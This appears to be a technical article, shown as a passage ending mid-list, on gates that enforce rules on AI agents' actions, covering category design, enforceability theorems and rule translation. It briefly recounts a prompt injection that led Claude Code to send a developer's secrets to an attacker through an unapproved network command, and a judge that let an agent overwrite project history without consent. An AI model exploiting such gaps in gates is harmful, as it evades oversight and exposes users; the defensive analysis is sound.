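# Enforcing rules on AI agents that act through text and code: how action categories fail and how to refine them

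## How a gate sorts an agent's actions into categories

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or booking a trip. The model then writes a request to use a tool, such as one to open a file, run a command or send a message. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Companies now use agents in software engineering, healthcare and customer service, and some of the agents' actions are hard to undo. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a misconfigured deployment, a wrong medicine recommendation and an unauthorised payment.

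Operators therefore place a gate between the model and its tools. A gate is software that examines a proposed action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or passes it to someone else to decide. It enforces a policy, which is a set of rules about what the agent may or may not do. Computer security has long used the term "reference monitor" for such a component. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google and several universities and companies, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. On that view, the gate has to stop a forbidden action whether it stems from an attacker's text, an error or a goal of the model's own.

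An agent can propose an endless variety of actions, so nobody can write down a verdict for each one in advance. Instead, the gate has to sort actions into categories and attach one of two or three verdicts to each category. Most of its errors come from that sorting.

### Why nobody can list the actions

An action is anything an agent asks other software to execute: a tool call, a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), a script or a message. The most structured of these is the typed tool call, which names an operation and supplies its arguments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the service receiving such a call can check who sent it, check that its arguments have the right form and keep a record. But correctly formed arguments can still be wrong, and a call that runs successfully can still break an institution's policy.

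An agent usually has a short list of tools, but the arguments it can give them make the number of possible actions enormous. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) observes that arguments often range over unbounded domains such as strings. For example, Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their code, takes a message with every saved change. The message can be almost any text, and there are more than 10¹⁹⁷ different texts of 100 printable characters. Even with a limit on length, there can be too many possible actions to list. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks a person to approve any shell command longer than 10,000 characters, but the set of shorter commands, though finite, is still far too large to list.

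Code adds a further difficulty because a gate may treat "run this command" as a single tool with a single text argument, even though the text can be a program that carries out any computation. What the program does may also depend on a file or a server's reply that nobody has examined by the time the gate must decide.

An action's surface form, meaning its text, also does not match one-to-one with its effect, meaning what it changes or discloses when it runs. An agent can often get the same effect with a differently written command. Anthropic's documentation warns that a Claude Code rule on shell commands matches the text of the command and misses the same program when the agent invokes it in a different form, so the rule is not a security boundary around the program. The effect of a command can also depend on where it runs. Deleting a folder does no harm in a scratch directory but a great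 deal in a production system.

Whether an action is allowed can depend on circumstances even when its text and effect stay the same. In Anand and colleagues' running example, a company's travel manual requires a check of the distance before any booking. The agent must not book a flight at step 2, before the check, but may book one at step 5, after it. The booking request alone doesn't show which case applies.

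### The sorting as a function

A little notation makes the problem precise. Let A be the set of all actions, each taken together with the circumstances in which the agent proposes it. Let C be a finite set of categories, where a category is a set of actions that the gate treats alike. The abstraction is the function

α : A → C

that assigns every action to its category. In the other direction, each category c stands for all the actions that α sends to it:

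γ(c) = { a ∈ A : α(a) = c }

A verdict function v then assigns a verdict to each category, so the gate's verdict on an action a is v(α(a)). Two actions in the same category always get the same verdict.

Some recent designs for agent gates use nearly this notation. *Agentao* (2026) defines its permission decision as a function that maps the tool, the arguments, the state of the running system and the policy in force to ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. *ActGov* (2026) makes the abstraction a separate step. One function turns the proposed call and its context into a set of records, such as a record of where a parameter came from, and the policy's tests then run on those records. A language model may help fill in a record, but it does not give the verdict.

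Commercial coding agents often sort commands by their wording. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule in Codex, the company's coding agent, names the opening words of a command and assigns "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden" to every command that begins with them. Claude Code uses patterns with a wildcard. The pattern `git log *` covers the commands that display a project's history, and `git *` covers every git command, including those that publish code. A command can match several rules, so both products need an order of precedence to give it a single verdict. Codex applies the most restrictive verdict among the matching rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

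Categories of about this width are normal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Nine of the 14 policy layers it found set rules per tool or per resource. Only three production systems set them per action or parameter, although that finer level dominates in academic designs.

### Mixed categories

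Suppose a rule divides all actions into permitted and forbidden ones. The gate can then make two kinds of error. A miss (a false negative) is a forbidden action that the gate allows, and a false block (a false positive) is a permitted action that the gate stops. A mixed category contains both permitted and forbidden actions.

A gate whose verdict depends only on the category gets at least one action wrong in every mixed category. If c is mixed, γ(c) contains some permitted action a and some forbidden action b. Since α(a) = α(b) = c, both get the verdict v(c). If v(c) is "allow", b is a miss, and if v(c) is "block", a is a false block. If a category is not mixed, one verdict is right for every action in it, and an operator who has chosen the wrong verdict can change it.

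Suppose an organisation has the rule "private code must not leave the organisation". Its gate has a single category, "git push", for commands that copy saved changes to a code repository, usually on another machine. The agent proposes 1,000 pushes, and 30 of them would send private code outside.

| Verdict on "git push" | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 30 | 0 |
| Block all | 0 | 970 |

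Allowing everything produces far fewer errors than blocking everything, but its errors are leaks rather than needless blocks. If a leak does more than about 32 times as much harm as a needless block (970 divided by 30), blocking everything does less harm overall. Neither policy is good, and mixing them at random doesn't help. A gate that blocks each push with probability q produces, on average, 30(1 − q) misses and 970q false blocks, so a coin toss gives 15 misses and 485 false blocks.

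If the gate referred every push to a person, that person would have to answer 1,000 questions, 970 of them about harmless pushes. They might well answer correctly, but only by looking up something the category leaves out, such as where the code is going.

Mixed categories have caused harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code in which instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to send secrets from a developer's machine to an attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it allowed a common network-testing command to run without approval, presumably because most uses of that command are harmless.

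*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), which describes keeping part of a research code away from a coding agent, reports the opposite error: blocking harmless commands. Its rules acted on whole command lines. In seven weeks of ordinary work the system refused 64 command lines, and 54 of those were chains in which only one command touched anything protected. The other commands in each chain were blocked too. Strictly speaking, the gate was right to refuse each chain, since each contained a forbidden part, so the false blocks appear only when the commands are counted separately. Codex splits simple chains and checks each command, which stops a dangerous command from getting through because it is chained to a permitted one. But it applies the strictest verdict to the whole line, so harmless commands are still blocked along with a forbidden one. If a script uses more advanced shell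 features, Codex treats the whole script as a single action.

### Three sources of error

A gate's decisions may not match its rule because a category is too coarse, because the gate puts an action in the wrong category, or because the written rule doesn't settle the case. Each problem has a different remedy.

A coarse category produces errors even when the gate sorts every action as its designers intended. The invented gate recognises every git push and still errs 30 or 970 times. The remedy is to split the category with a predicate, a yes-or-no test on an action or its circumstances. Anthropic made this kind of change to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the user. The reviewing model now gets a check on whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the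 same push can be routine or a leak, depending on where it goes.

Misplacement is a failure to compute α correctly. A parser may misread a command, or a judge (a fallible classifier, usually a language model, that evaluates a predicate or a whole action) may misjudge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses the company examined, the judge recognised the danger, such as a push that overwrites a project's history, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a project), and the judge took this as permission for the overwriting, which the user had never mentioned. The judge's written instructions cover such a case, since they count whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Finer categories would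 not have helped here, because the right category already existed and the judge put the action in a different one.

Unsettled rules are harder to deal with. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that in the instruction "do not share sensitive data", the meaning of "sensitive" depends on context and can't be expressed in formal policy languages. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that even a perfect model could not resolve some ambiguities, because the answer depends on facts about the user that are not in the request. The invented rule is also incomplete. It doesn't settle whether code leaves the organisation when it goes to a contractor's server, or whether a file is still private if half of it comes from a public library. The figure of 30 forbidden pushes assumes that somebody has answered such questions. Until somebody does, blocking the push to the contractor's server is neither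 a correct block nor a false one, and improving the software cannot settle which it is.

The people responsible for the rule first review the disputed case with all its facts. If they cannot agree on a verdict, the rule needs work. If they agree on one and the gate got it wrong, the next step is to check whether the action fits the definition of the category the gate put it in. If it does not fit, the gate misplaced the action. If it does fit, either the category is too coarse, or the category is not mixed and its verdict is wrong.

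Splitting a category into finer ones can remove some errors caused by coarseness, but it also creates new chances to misplace actions. For example, splitting "git push" by destination requires the gate to determine the destination, which it may get wrong. If it files a push to a public repository under "private", the actions it treats as private will include a public one, however the category is defined. Only measurement can show whether the split was worth making.

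### Soundness and precision

In program analysis terms, a gate is sound with respect to a rule if it has no misses, and precise if few of its blocks are false. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, measures precision as the share of reported violations that are real, and calls an analysis complete if it has no false alarms.

Meyer remarks that a gate can be made sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. The invented gate that blocks all pushes is sound, but only 30 of the 1,000 pushes it blocks are leaks, a precision of 3%. Blocking a random half of the pushes gives up soundness and leaves the expected precision at 3%, because random selection doesn't distinguish leaks from routine pushes. It is generally impossible to have both soundness and completeness in full when analyzing programs, because Rice's theorem rules it out for all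 sufficiently interesting questions about what programs do.

Soundness and completeness also depend on a decision about what counts as a violation. Meyer's example is a bank's fraud filter that turns down a genuine purchase. The filter is incomplete for the bank, which wants to stop fraud, but unsound for the customer, who wants to be able to pay. A gate's soundness is therefore undefined until the rule it enforces is settled.

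If a tool can't be both sound and complete, Meyer would generally give up some completeness, since a missed error does more damage than a false alarm. But he adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that gives so many useless warnings that the useful ones are hard to find. Users similarly bypass gates that interrupt too often. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to let shell commands run without asking them, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any program. Such a broad rule puts very different commands into one large mixed category and allows them all.

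Researchers in program analysis have studied this trade-off since *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented a unified mathematical model of static analysis, which derives facts about a program without running it. A program can have infinitely many executions, so an analyser works with coarser descriptions of them. An analyser that records only whether each number is positive, negative or zero can determine that the product of two negative numbers is positive, but not the sign of the sum of a positive and a negative number. That sign depends on the numbers' sizes, which the analyser doesn't record, so its only sound answer is that the sum may be positive, negative or zero.

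## Checking whether a rule can be enforced at all

Some rules cannot be enforced without errors by any gate, however much it records about each action. One example is "Every payment must eventually be confirmed." When the agent proposes a payment, the confirmation has not happened yet, and the gate can't take the money back if the confirmation never comes. In other cases, more detail does help. For example, an analyser that ignores the sizes of numbers cannot work out the sign of every sum, but a more detailed analyser can.

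It is worth finding this out before building the gate. A gate that can only allow or block actions can enforce a rule without misses or false blocks only if the rule passes four tests:

- An observer can tell whether a run of the agent broke the rule by looking at that run alone.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of actions.
- The gate sees every action that matters to the rule and can stop it before it takes effect.
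- The gate can work out, at the moment it decides, every fact on which the verdict depends.

If a rule fails a test, its owner can often replace it with a stricter rule that passes, but the stricter rule will wrongly block more actions.

### Violations that show up in a finite record

A trace is the sequence of actions an agent carries out. Theorists usually treat traces as infinite, since an agent may run indefinitely. A rule divides traces into compliant and non-compliant ones. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a trace that no continuation can make compliant. For example, once an agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, nothing it does later can undo the leak.

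A safety property is a rule for which every non-compliant trace has a bad prefix. In symbols, let A be the set of actions and P the set of compliant infinite traces. P is a safety property if, for every trace x outside P, there is a number n such that

x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y.

"Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't refer to how serious the harm is. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, an answer could still come.

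In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to judge each execution separately and reject every violation after finitely many steps. It also can't allow a violation that the program might repair later, because the program might stop first.

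One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. A two-state machine can enforce this rule. In the first state, the program may do anything. Once the program reads a file, the machine moves to the second state, in which it terminates the program at any attempt to send. Schneider cautions that this works only if the test for "send" covers every way of sending a message, including ways deep in the system. A gate for an agent has the same problem when it recognises commands by their wording.

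A rule against leaking information cannot be checked by looking at one run alone, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce something stricter, such as the rule against sending after reading. As a result, they also terminate a program that reads a public file and then sends a harmless greeting.

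A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. "No user waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, because a wait of 61 seconds is a bad prefix. But a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the wait exceeds the limit.

### What the gate can do and when

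Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared three ways of enforcing a rule on a program: analysing it before it runs, monitoring it while it runs, and rewriting it before it runs. Advance analysis can enforce exactly the decidable rules, those for which some algorithm always stops with the right yes or no. Monitoring can enforce more rules, but only ones whose every violation an algorithm can detect in finite time, and even then the monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent it.

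In their example, a service lends a resource to programs and cannot take it back by force. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. The rule forbids a program from using the resource after announcing this. A monitor can easily detect a forbidden use, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the announcement whether the program will ever use the resource again, which no algorithm can do for every program. An agent's gate is in a similar position when the agent asks for a password that nobody can revoke. The gate's last chance to enforce a rule about using the password is when it decides whether to hand it over.

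Rewriting a program can enforce some rules that monitoring it cannot. Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. A monitor can't enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. But a rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file, without checking whether the program would have misused the information.

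A monitor can also hold actions back and release them later. Edit automata, a formal model of this approach, can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can enforce the payment rule by keeping each payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrives. Hamlen and colleagues point out that if every run is finite, it can enforce any computable rule by withholding everything until the run ends and then releasing or discarding it all. Withholding everything is little use for an agent, which usually needs the result of one action to choose the next.

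### The exact limit for a gate before irreversible actions

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out which rules a gate can still enforce when it acts before each of an agent's actions and nobody can undo those actions. The gate sees the actions carried out so far, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed list of predicates, Π. For this theorem, Ray assumes that the answers are always right.

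The gate has to meet two requirements. It must be sound, meaning that no sequence of proposals ever leads it to let a bad prefix happen. It must also be transparent, meaning that if the proposals form a compliant trace, it allows every one of them unchanged. Ray's Theorem 1 then states that, for any rule P that at least one trace satisfies,

a deterministic gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[𝒯; Π].

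Good(P) is the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix. RA[𝒯; Π] is the class of sets that a register automaton can recognise. The automaton has finitely many states and some storage for data and counters, and it can apply the tests in 𝒯 to the data and look up the answers in Π. If the gate may run any algorithm, the second condition is instead that some algorithm, given the answers in Π, can decide whether a finite trace is good.

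One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks an action exactly when it would turn a good trace into a bad one. The gate is sound because it keeps the trace good at every step, and a trace can violate a safety property only if it has a bad prefix. It is transparent because a compliant trace has no bad prefix, so the gate never blocks any of its actions.

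For the other direction, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent but P is not a safety property. Then some violating trace x has no bad prefix, so every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of a compliant trace. Suppose the agent proposes the actions x₁, x₂, … in order. When the gate reaches xₜ, it has the same information it would have on a compliant trace that starts with the same t actions. Transparency requires the gate to allow xₜ on that compliant trace, and because the gate is deterministic, it must also allow xₜ here. The gate therefore allows every action of x, which violates P and contradicts the assumption that the gate is sound.

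We still need to show that the gate can be used to recognise good traces. To do this, we run the gate on a finite trace and reject the trace at the first action the gate does not allow. A good trace has a compliant continuation, so by transparency the gate allows every action in it. If the trace contains a bad prefix, soundness ensures that the gate stops it by the end of that prefix. The gate is therefore an automaton for Good(P).

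For example, a trace with "pay" and no later confirmation breaks the payment rule, but it has no bad prefix because a confirmation could always come next. Blocking the payment interferes with an agent that was going to confirm, while allowing it lets an agent that never confirms break the rule. Ray shows that deciding at random does not help if the gate has to be sound and transparent with probability one. Replacing the payment doesn't help either, because a different action is no longer what a compliant agent proposed, and an equivalent payment raises the same problem.

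The rule's owner can instead change the rule to a safety property, such as "the agent must obtain confirmation before it pays" or "after a payment, the agent may do nothing else until it has confirmed". Schneider gave a rule similar to the second for a seller who has received payment, and noted that the seller can simply stop and never provide the service. Likewise, an agent that pays and then halts complies with the second rule but leaves the payment unconfirmed.

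### Facts in the data and facts that need judgement

Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. It must not send more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day. It must send nothing after the user revokes its access. It must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list.

All three are safety properties, but checking them requires different kinds of facts. The payment limit requires a counter for each recipient and day, plus a clock that the agent cannot alter. With a limit of $500, the gate allows a $300 transfer, blocks another $250 to the same recipient because the total would be $550, and then allows $200, which brings the total to $500. The revocation rule requires only a record of whether the user has revoked access. Ordinary code can check both rules from data without judging what anything means.

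Only half of the email rule is easy to check. A gate can look up the recipient on the approved list, but "contains personal data" is a semantic predicate, meaning it depends on what the text means. A first name next to a diagnosis may identify a patient in a small clinic but not in a large city. In practice a fallible judge has to decide whether the text contains personal data, so Theorem 1 guarantees less than it seems to. The gate perfectly enforces the rule "never email text that the judge flags to an unapproved recipient", which differs from the intended rule wherever the judge is wrong. For such predicates Ray turns to statistics and asks how few false blocks a gate can achieve at a given rate of misses.

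A rule writer may also want software to detect a rule that can never block anything, perhaps because of a typing error. Ray proves that no algorithm can do this for every rule if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. An algorithm exists for a more limited language, in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. That language still covers daily payment limits and revocation, so a designer who needs only such rules has good reason to use it.

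### Programs that have not run yet

When an agent proposes to run a script, the gate may have to judge everything the script will do. No code can correctly compute "this script never deletes a customer record" for every script, even though it looks like an ordinary predicate that one could add to Π. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour.

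The usual version of the theorem concerns the results that programs return. A program can do harm without ever returning a result, so Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version for the actions that programs perform. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies the same difficulty for a gatekeeper that reads an AI assistant's programs before they run. Both rely on a construction that one can describe as "solve this puzzle, then do the forbidden thing":

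1. Take any computation M. It may stop at some point or run forever.
2. Write a program that carries out M internally, without any outside effect, and performs the forbidden operation if M stops.
3. This program is safe exactly when M runs forever.
4. A gate that always gave the right verdict on such programs would therefore determine, for every computation, whether it ever stops.

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and looping forever if it is "stops". The algorithm would therefore be wrong about that program.

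Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's famous conjecture, no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a gate that certified the program as safe would have proved the conjecture.

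For a prohibition the difficulty is one-sided. If a program will perform the forbidden operation, running it for long enough confirms the violation. If it won't, no amount of watching confirms that, and Pérez-Acle proves that no other kind of machine-checkable evidence can do so for every safe program either. He also considers two other requirements, which fare worse:

| Requirement on a program | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can a checker confirm every compliant program? |
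|---|---|---|
| It never performs the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| It publishes the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |
| Any of these, within the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, but sometimes only by spending about T steps |

Leaks are hard to confirm because a slow program can look like a leaking one. Suppose a program publishes a number when the secret is 0 and has so far published nothing when the secret is 1. This may be a leak, or the second run may be about to publish the same number. In Pérez-Acle's model, the observer sees what the program publishes but not when, so the delay does not count as a leak.

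The last row of the table covers the case where a gate only has to check what a program does in its first T steps. The gate can do this by running the program in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A short program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it within T steps is wrong.

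The same argument applies to real computers, whose memory is finite. A program with m bits of memory has about 2ᵐ possible states, so if it has not misbehaved after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never misbehave. The question is decidable, but in the worst case a correct answer takes on the order of 2ᵐ steps. For a program with 100 bits of memory, that is about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

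A gate can avoid the problem by checking the script's operations as they happen, so it doesn't need to predict them. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce "never perform one of these operations" if and only if the operations form a fixed list and the monitor can see and stop each one. An operator who wants to protect customer records therefore does better with a gate at the database, which sees each attempt to delete, than with one that reads scripts. This does not work if the harm lies in the content of something delivered, such as a file that another machine will run as a program. The monitor then has to judge the file before delivery, which again requires predicting what the program will do.

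### Allowing only what the gate can check

A gate that must decide in advance can still avoid every miss if it doesn't have to allow every safe program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs a gate is obliged to allow from those it is merely permitted to allow. Let O be the obligatory ones, S all the safe ones, and L those that the gate actually admits. The gate meets its obligations and admits nothing forbidden if

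O ⊆ L ⊆ S.

A gate that always returns a decision can do this exactly when some decidable set L lies between O and S. If the gate may keep a program waiting indefinitely, L only needs an algorithm that eventually confirms every member of L and never confirms anything else.

Suppose an agent's work requires three test scripts that people have reviewed, and its operator doesn't mind if it can run nothing else. The gate can admit a proposed script only if it matches one of the three texts character for character, without analyzing what the script does. But if the operator insists that the agent be able to run every safe script, then O equals S, so L must also equal S, which is the exact classification that Rice's theorem rules out.

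Some existing systems accept a program only if it is proven to obey a rule. The eBPF verifier checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel and rejects any that it can't prove safe. With proof-carrying code, the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the rule. The proof can be very hard to find, but the recipient only has to check it, which is mechanical.

The gate also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rules themselves, so adding rules can never make the gate accept every safe program. To see how large the loss can be, he classified every model of a certain simple kind and compared the results with a crude test that accepts a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The test accepted 71.9% of the safe models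 with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. An exact algorithm exists for models this small, so these rejections came from the crude test and were avoidable.

### Whether the theorems show that guardrails cannot work

Amer and colleagues begin with a theorem about models that can produce every finite text. For such a model, a filter that is right about every text exists only if the rule is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts, and a filter that catches every violation also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. The theorem does not by itself show that guardrails, as developers often call gates and output filters, cannot work.

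A filter that wrongly blocks infinitely many permitted outputs may still do so rarely. Amer and colleagues prove that for any rule and any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a filter that has no misses and hardly ever blocks a permitted output. For example, a filter can keep the rate of false blocks below 1% by passing only the permitted texts in a finite set that makes up more than 99% of what the model produces. Building this filter requires knowing which texts in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable rule no single algorithm can determine this for every such set. Similarly, if the length of texts is limited, a table with the right verdict for every possible text exists in principle, but nobody could write it down.

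Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that the hard cases are rare among ordinary programs, at least very simple ones. He generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length. Running them for 32 steps missed at most 0.2%, and running them for 128 or more missed none. However, random instructions don't represent the scripts an agent writes well, so these rates are weak evidence about any real gate.

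Programs written against a particular checker gave the opposite result. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to contradict it. The one that ran the program for the whole time limit was always right, and the other seven were wrong at every time limit he tried. A low average error therefore gives poor protection against someone looking for the exceptions. Suppose attackers account for one use in 1,000, half of those uses get a forbidden action past the gate, and each success costs $10,000. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use, even if the gate makes no errors in ordinary use.

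The theorems show that no product can read any script and always tell correctly whether it is safe to run, so buyers should not believe a promise to do this and regulators should not demand it. Amer and colleagues recommend that a requirement defined by meaning or effect state the error rate it tolerates and the kinds of use and attacker it assumes. Pérez-Acle recommends rewording the requirement so that something the program visibly does is enough to establish compliance. For example, no checker can confirm every program that "never writes without authorisation", but a checker can confirm every program that calls a specified audit function on a specified input by running the program on that input until the call happens.

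## Turning a written rule into categories a machine can test

Rewording a rule so that compliance can be checked from something visible is only one step in translating it for a machine. People write rules as sentences, such as "run the full test suite before committing", but a gate can only evaluate predicates. With k predicates, it can sort actions into at most 2ᵏ categories. A rule that passes every test of enforceability can still lose its meaning in translation. The sentence may contain a word whose meaning is disputed, or leave out a fact that the predicate needs. Even if both problems are solved, the translator may write predicates that express a different rule.

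### Clear cases and disputed ones

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely won't settle the question. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by debatable cases, and that a judge who decides a debatable case has to make a choice. Philosophers of law call this open texture, a term Friedrich Waismann introduced for the possibility that any empirical word will turn out to be vague in some unforeseen case. A longer definition doesn't remove it. If the park's managers add bicycles and skates to the rule, it may still be unclear whether the rule covers an electric scooter.

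Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same year with a harder example. Suppose veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it wouldn't disturb the park's quiet or endanger anyone. Fuller concluded that people can't apply even the apparently clear part of a rule without considering what the rule is for.

Both points apply to agents. Under the rule "never delete customer data", a customer's account record is a clear case, but a cached copy of the record or a line in an error log that happens to contain an email address is debatable. The rule's owner has to settle these cases, as with code pushed to a contractor's server. Fuller's point applies when a customer exercises a legal right to have an account erased. The rule's wording clearly forbids the agent from deleting the account, but the company is legally required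 to delete it.

Disputed wording is in one way a worse problem for a gate than for a court, because a court hears arguments about one case after the event, while a gate applies the translator's choice in advance to every action that fits the predicate. But the designer of an agent can often remove the need to interpret a disputed word. If an airline's agent can cancel a booking only by calling a cancellation tool, nobody needs to debate what counts as a cancellation. The rule's author is also usually available to answer questions, as a legislature seldom is.

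Many rules for agents are hard to translate simply because they leave out details that people on the project already know. "The full test suite" isn't especially vague to those people, but it doesn't name the command that runs the tests.

### What instruction files leave out

Software projects now keep written instructions for coding agents in files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divided 84 such files from 64 popular repositories into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 (64%) were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest described the project. Language models labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

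The researchers then asked what a machine would have to examine to check each policy:

| What the check has to examine | Share of policies | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single event, such as one command | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
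| Several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

Zheng and colleagues call the 1,127 policies in the last three groups system-observable. Only 26.4% of these are self-contained, meaning their text includes every command, path and pattern the check needs. Another 64.2% depend on facts about the project, such as which files count as "upstream source code". The remaining 9.4% depend on the current task. For example, checking "Do not update dependencies without approval" requires knowing whether the user has approved an update.

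Someone who had only the instruction files could therefore write complete checks for about 300 of the 1,361 policies. Policies that span several events need outside facts most often, in 95% of cases. These proportions come from public code repositories, with a preference for projects about AI agents, and a bank's written procedures may well be more explicit. But wherever the text is incomplete, the person or model that supplies what is missing also determines part of what the rule means.

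### From a sentence to a check

One of the projects in the study, written in the programming language Go, has a rule that tests must run before a commit (a saved set of changes in Git). Zheng and colleagues translated it for ActPlane, their system for enforcing such rules in the operating system. The translation needed a decision about each part of the sentence:

- "Committing" became the execution of `git commit`.
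- "The test suite" became the execution of `go test`.
- "Run" became "finish with exit code 0", the code by which a program reports success.
- "Before" became "since the agent last wrote to a file whose name ends in .go".

Suppose the agent proposes a commit at step t, having last changed a Go file at step w. The check is then

allow the commit ⇔ there is a step r with w < r < t at which `go test` finished successfully.

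If the agent edits a file at step 3, passes the tests at step 5, edits again at step 8 and tries to commit at step 9, the check fails because the only successful run came before the latest edit. A weaker translation of "before" that required only some earlier successful run would have allowed this commit, untested code included. The predicates sort actions into three categories: actions that aren't commits, commits with a successful run since the latest edit, and commits without one, which are the only actions blocked.

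The check is reasonable, but it differs from the written rule, "run the full test suite before committing". It is stricter in one respect, because the rule only requires the agent to run the tests, while the check requires them to pass. It would wrongly block a programmer who deliberately commits a failing test to record a bug for somebody else to fix. It is looser in other respects. The condition names `go test` without specifying which parts of the project the run must cover, so it doesn't enforce "full", although the message the agent receives after a block recommends the command for the whole project. The check also doesn't require a new run after a change to a configuration file or test data, even though such a change can break the tests. Some of these differences may suit the project, but only its maintainers can say which.

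Models can now do this translation cheaply. An agent running GPT-5.5 wrote rules for all 607 policies that ActPlane can enforce, at about 3 cents each, and only two needed a second attempt before the software accepted them. An accepted rule is well formed but may still be wrong. In a separate trial, Zheng and colleagues had another model translate 38 of the policies and tested the results on 190 sequences of coding work, of which 76 complied with the policy. ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76, and 17 of those errors came from rules that were broader than the original sentence. Rules that were too narrow missed violations. Some of the compliant sequences were designed to come close to a violation, so wrongful interventions would probably be less frequent in ordinary work.

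### Compiling a policy document

Companies often have a whole document of rules, which a compiler can translate in one go. In October 2026, Yu, Kim and Choi described such a compiler in *NOMOS* and counted the errors that arose inside it. They tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's written policy.

A compiled rule in NOMOS names a predicate, the tools that the rule guards and the sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a tool while its predicate is true, and a "precondition" blocks the tool until its predicate becomes true. If the gate lacks a fact it needs to test the predicate, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule lets it through. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

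People have to prepare the vocabulary by hand. For three τ²-bench domains it has 34 predicates, such as "the cabin is basic economy". Each comes with code to evaluate it, a list of the tool arguments it reads and a list of the tools that can change its answer in the customer's favour. The compiler then works in four passes:

1. PARSE divides the document into clauses.
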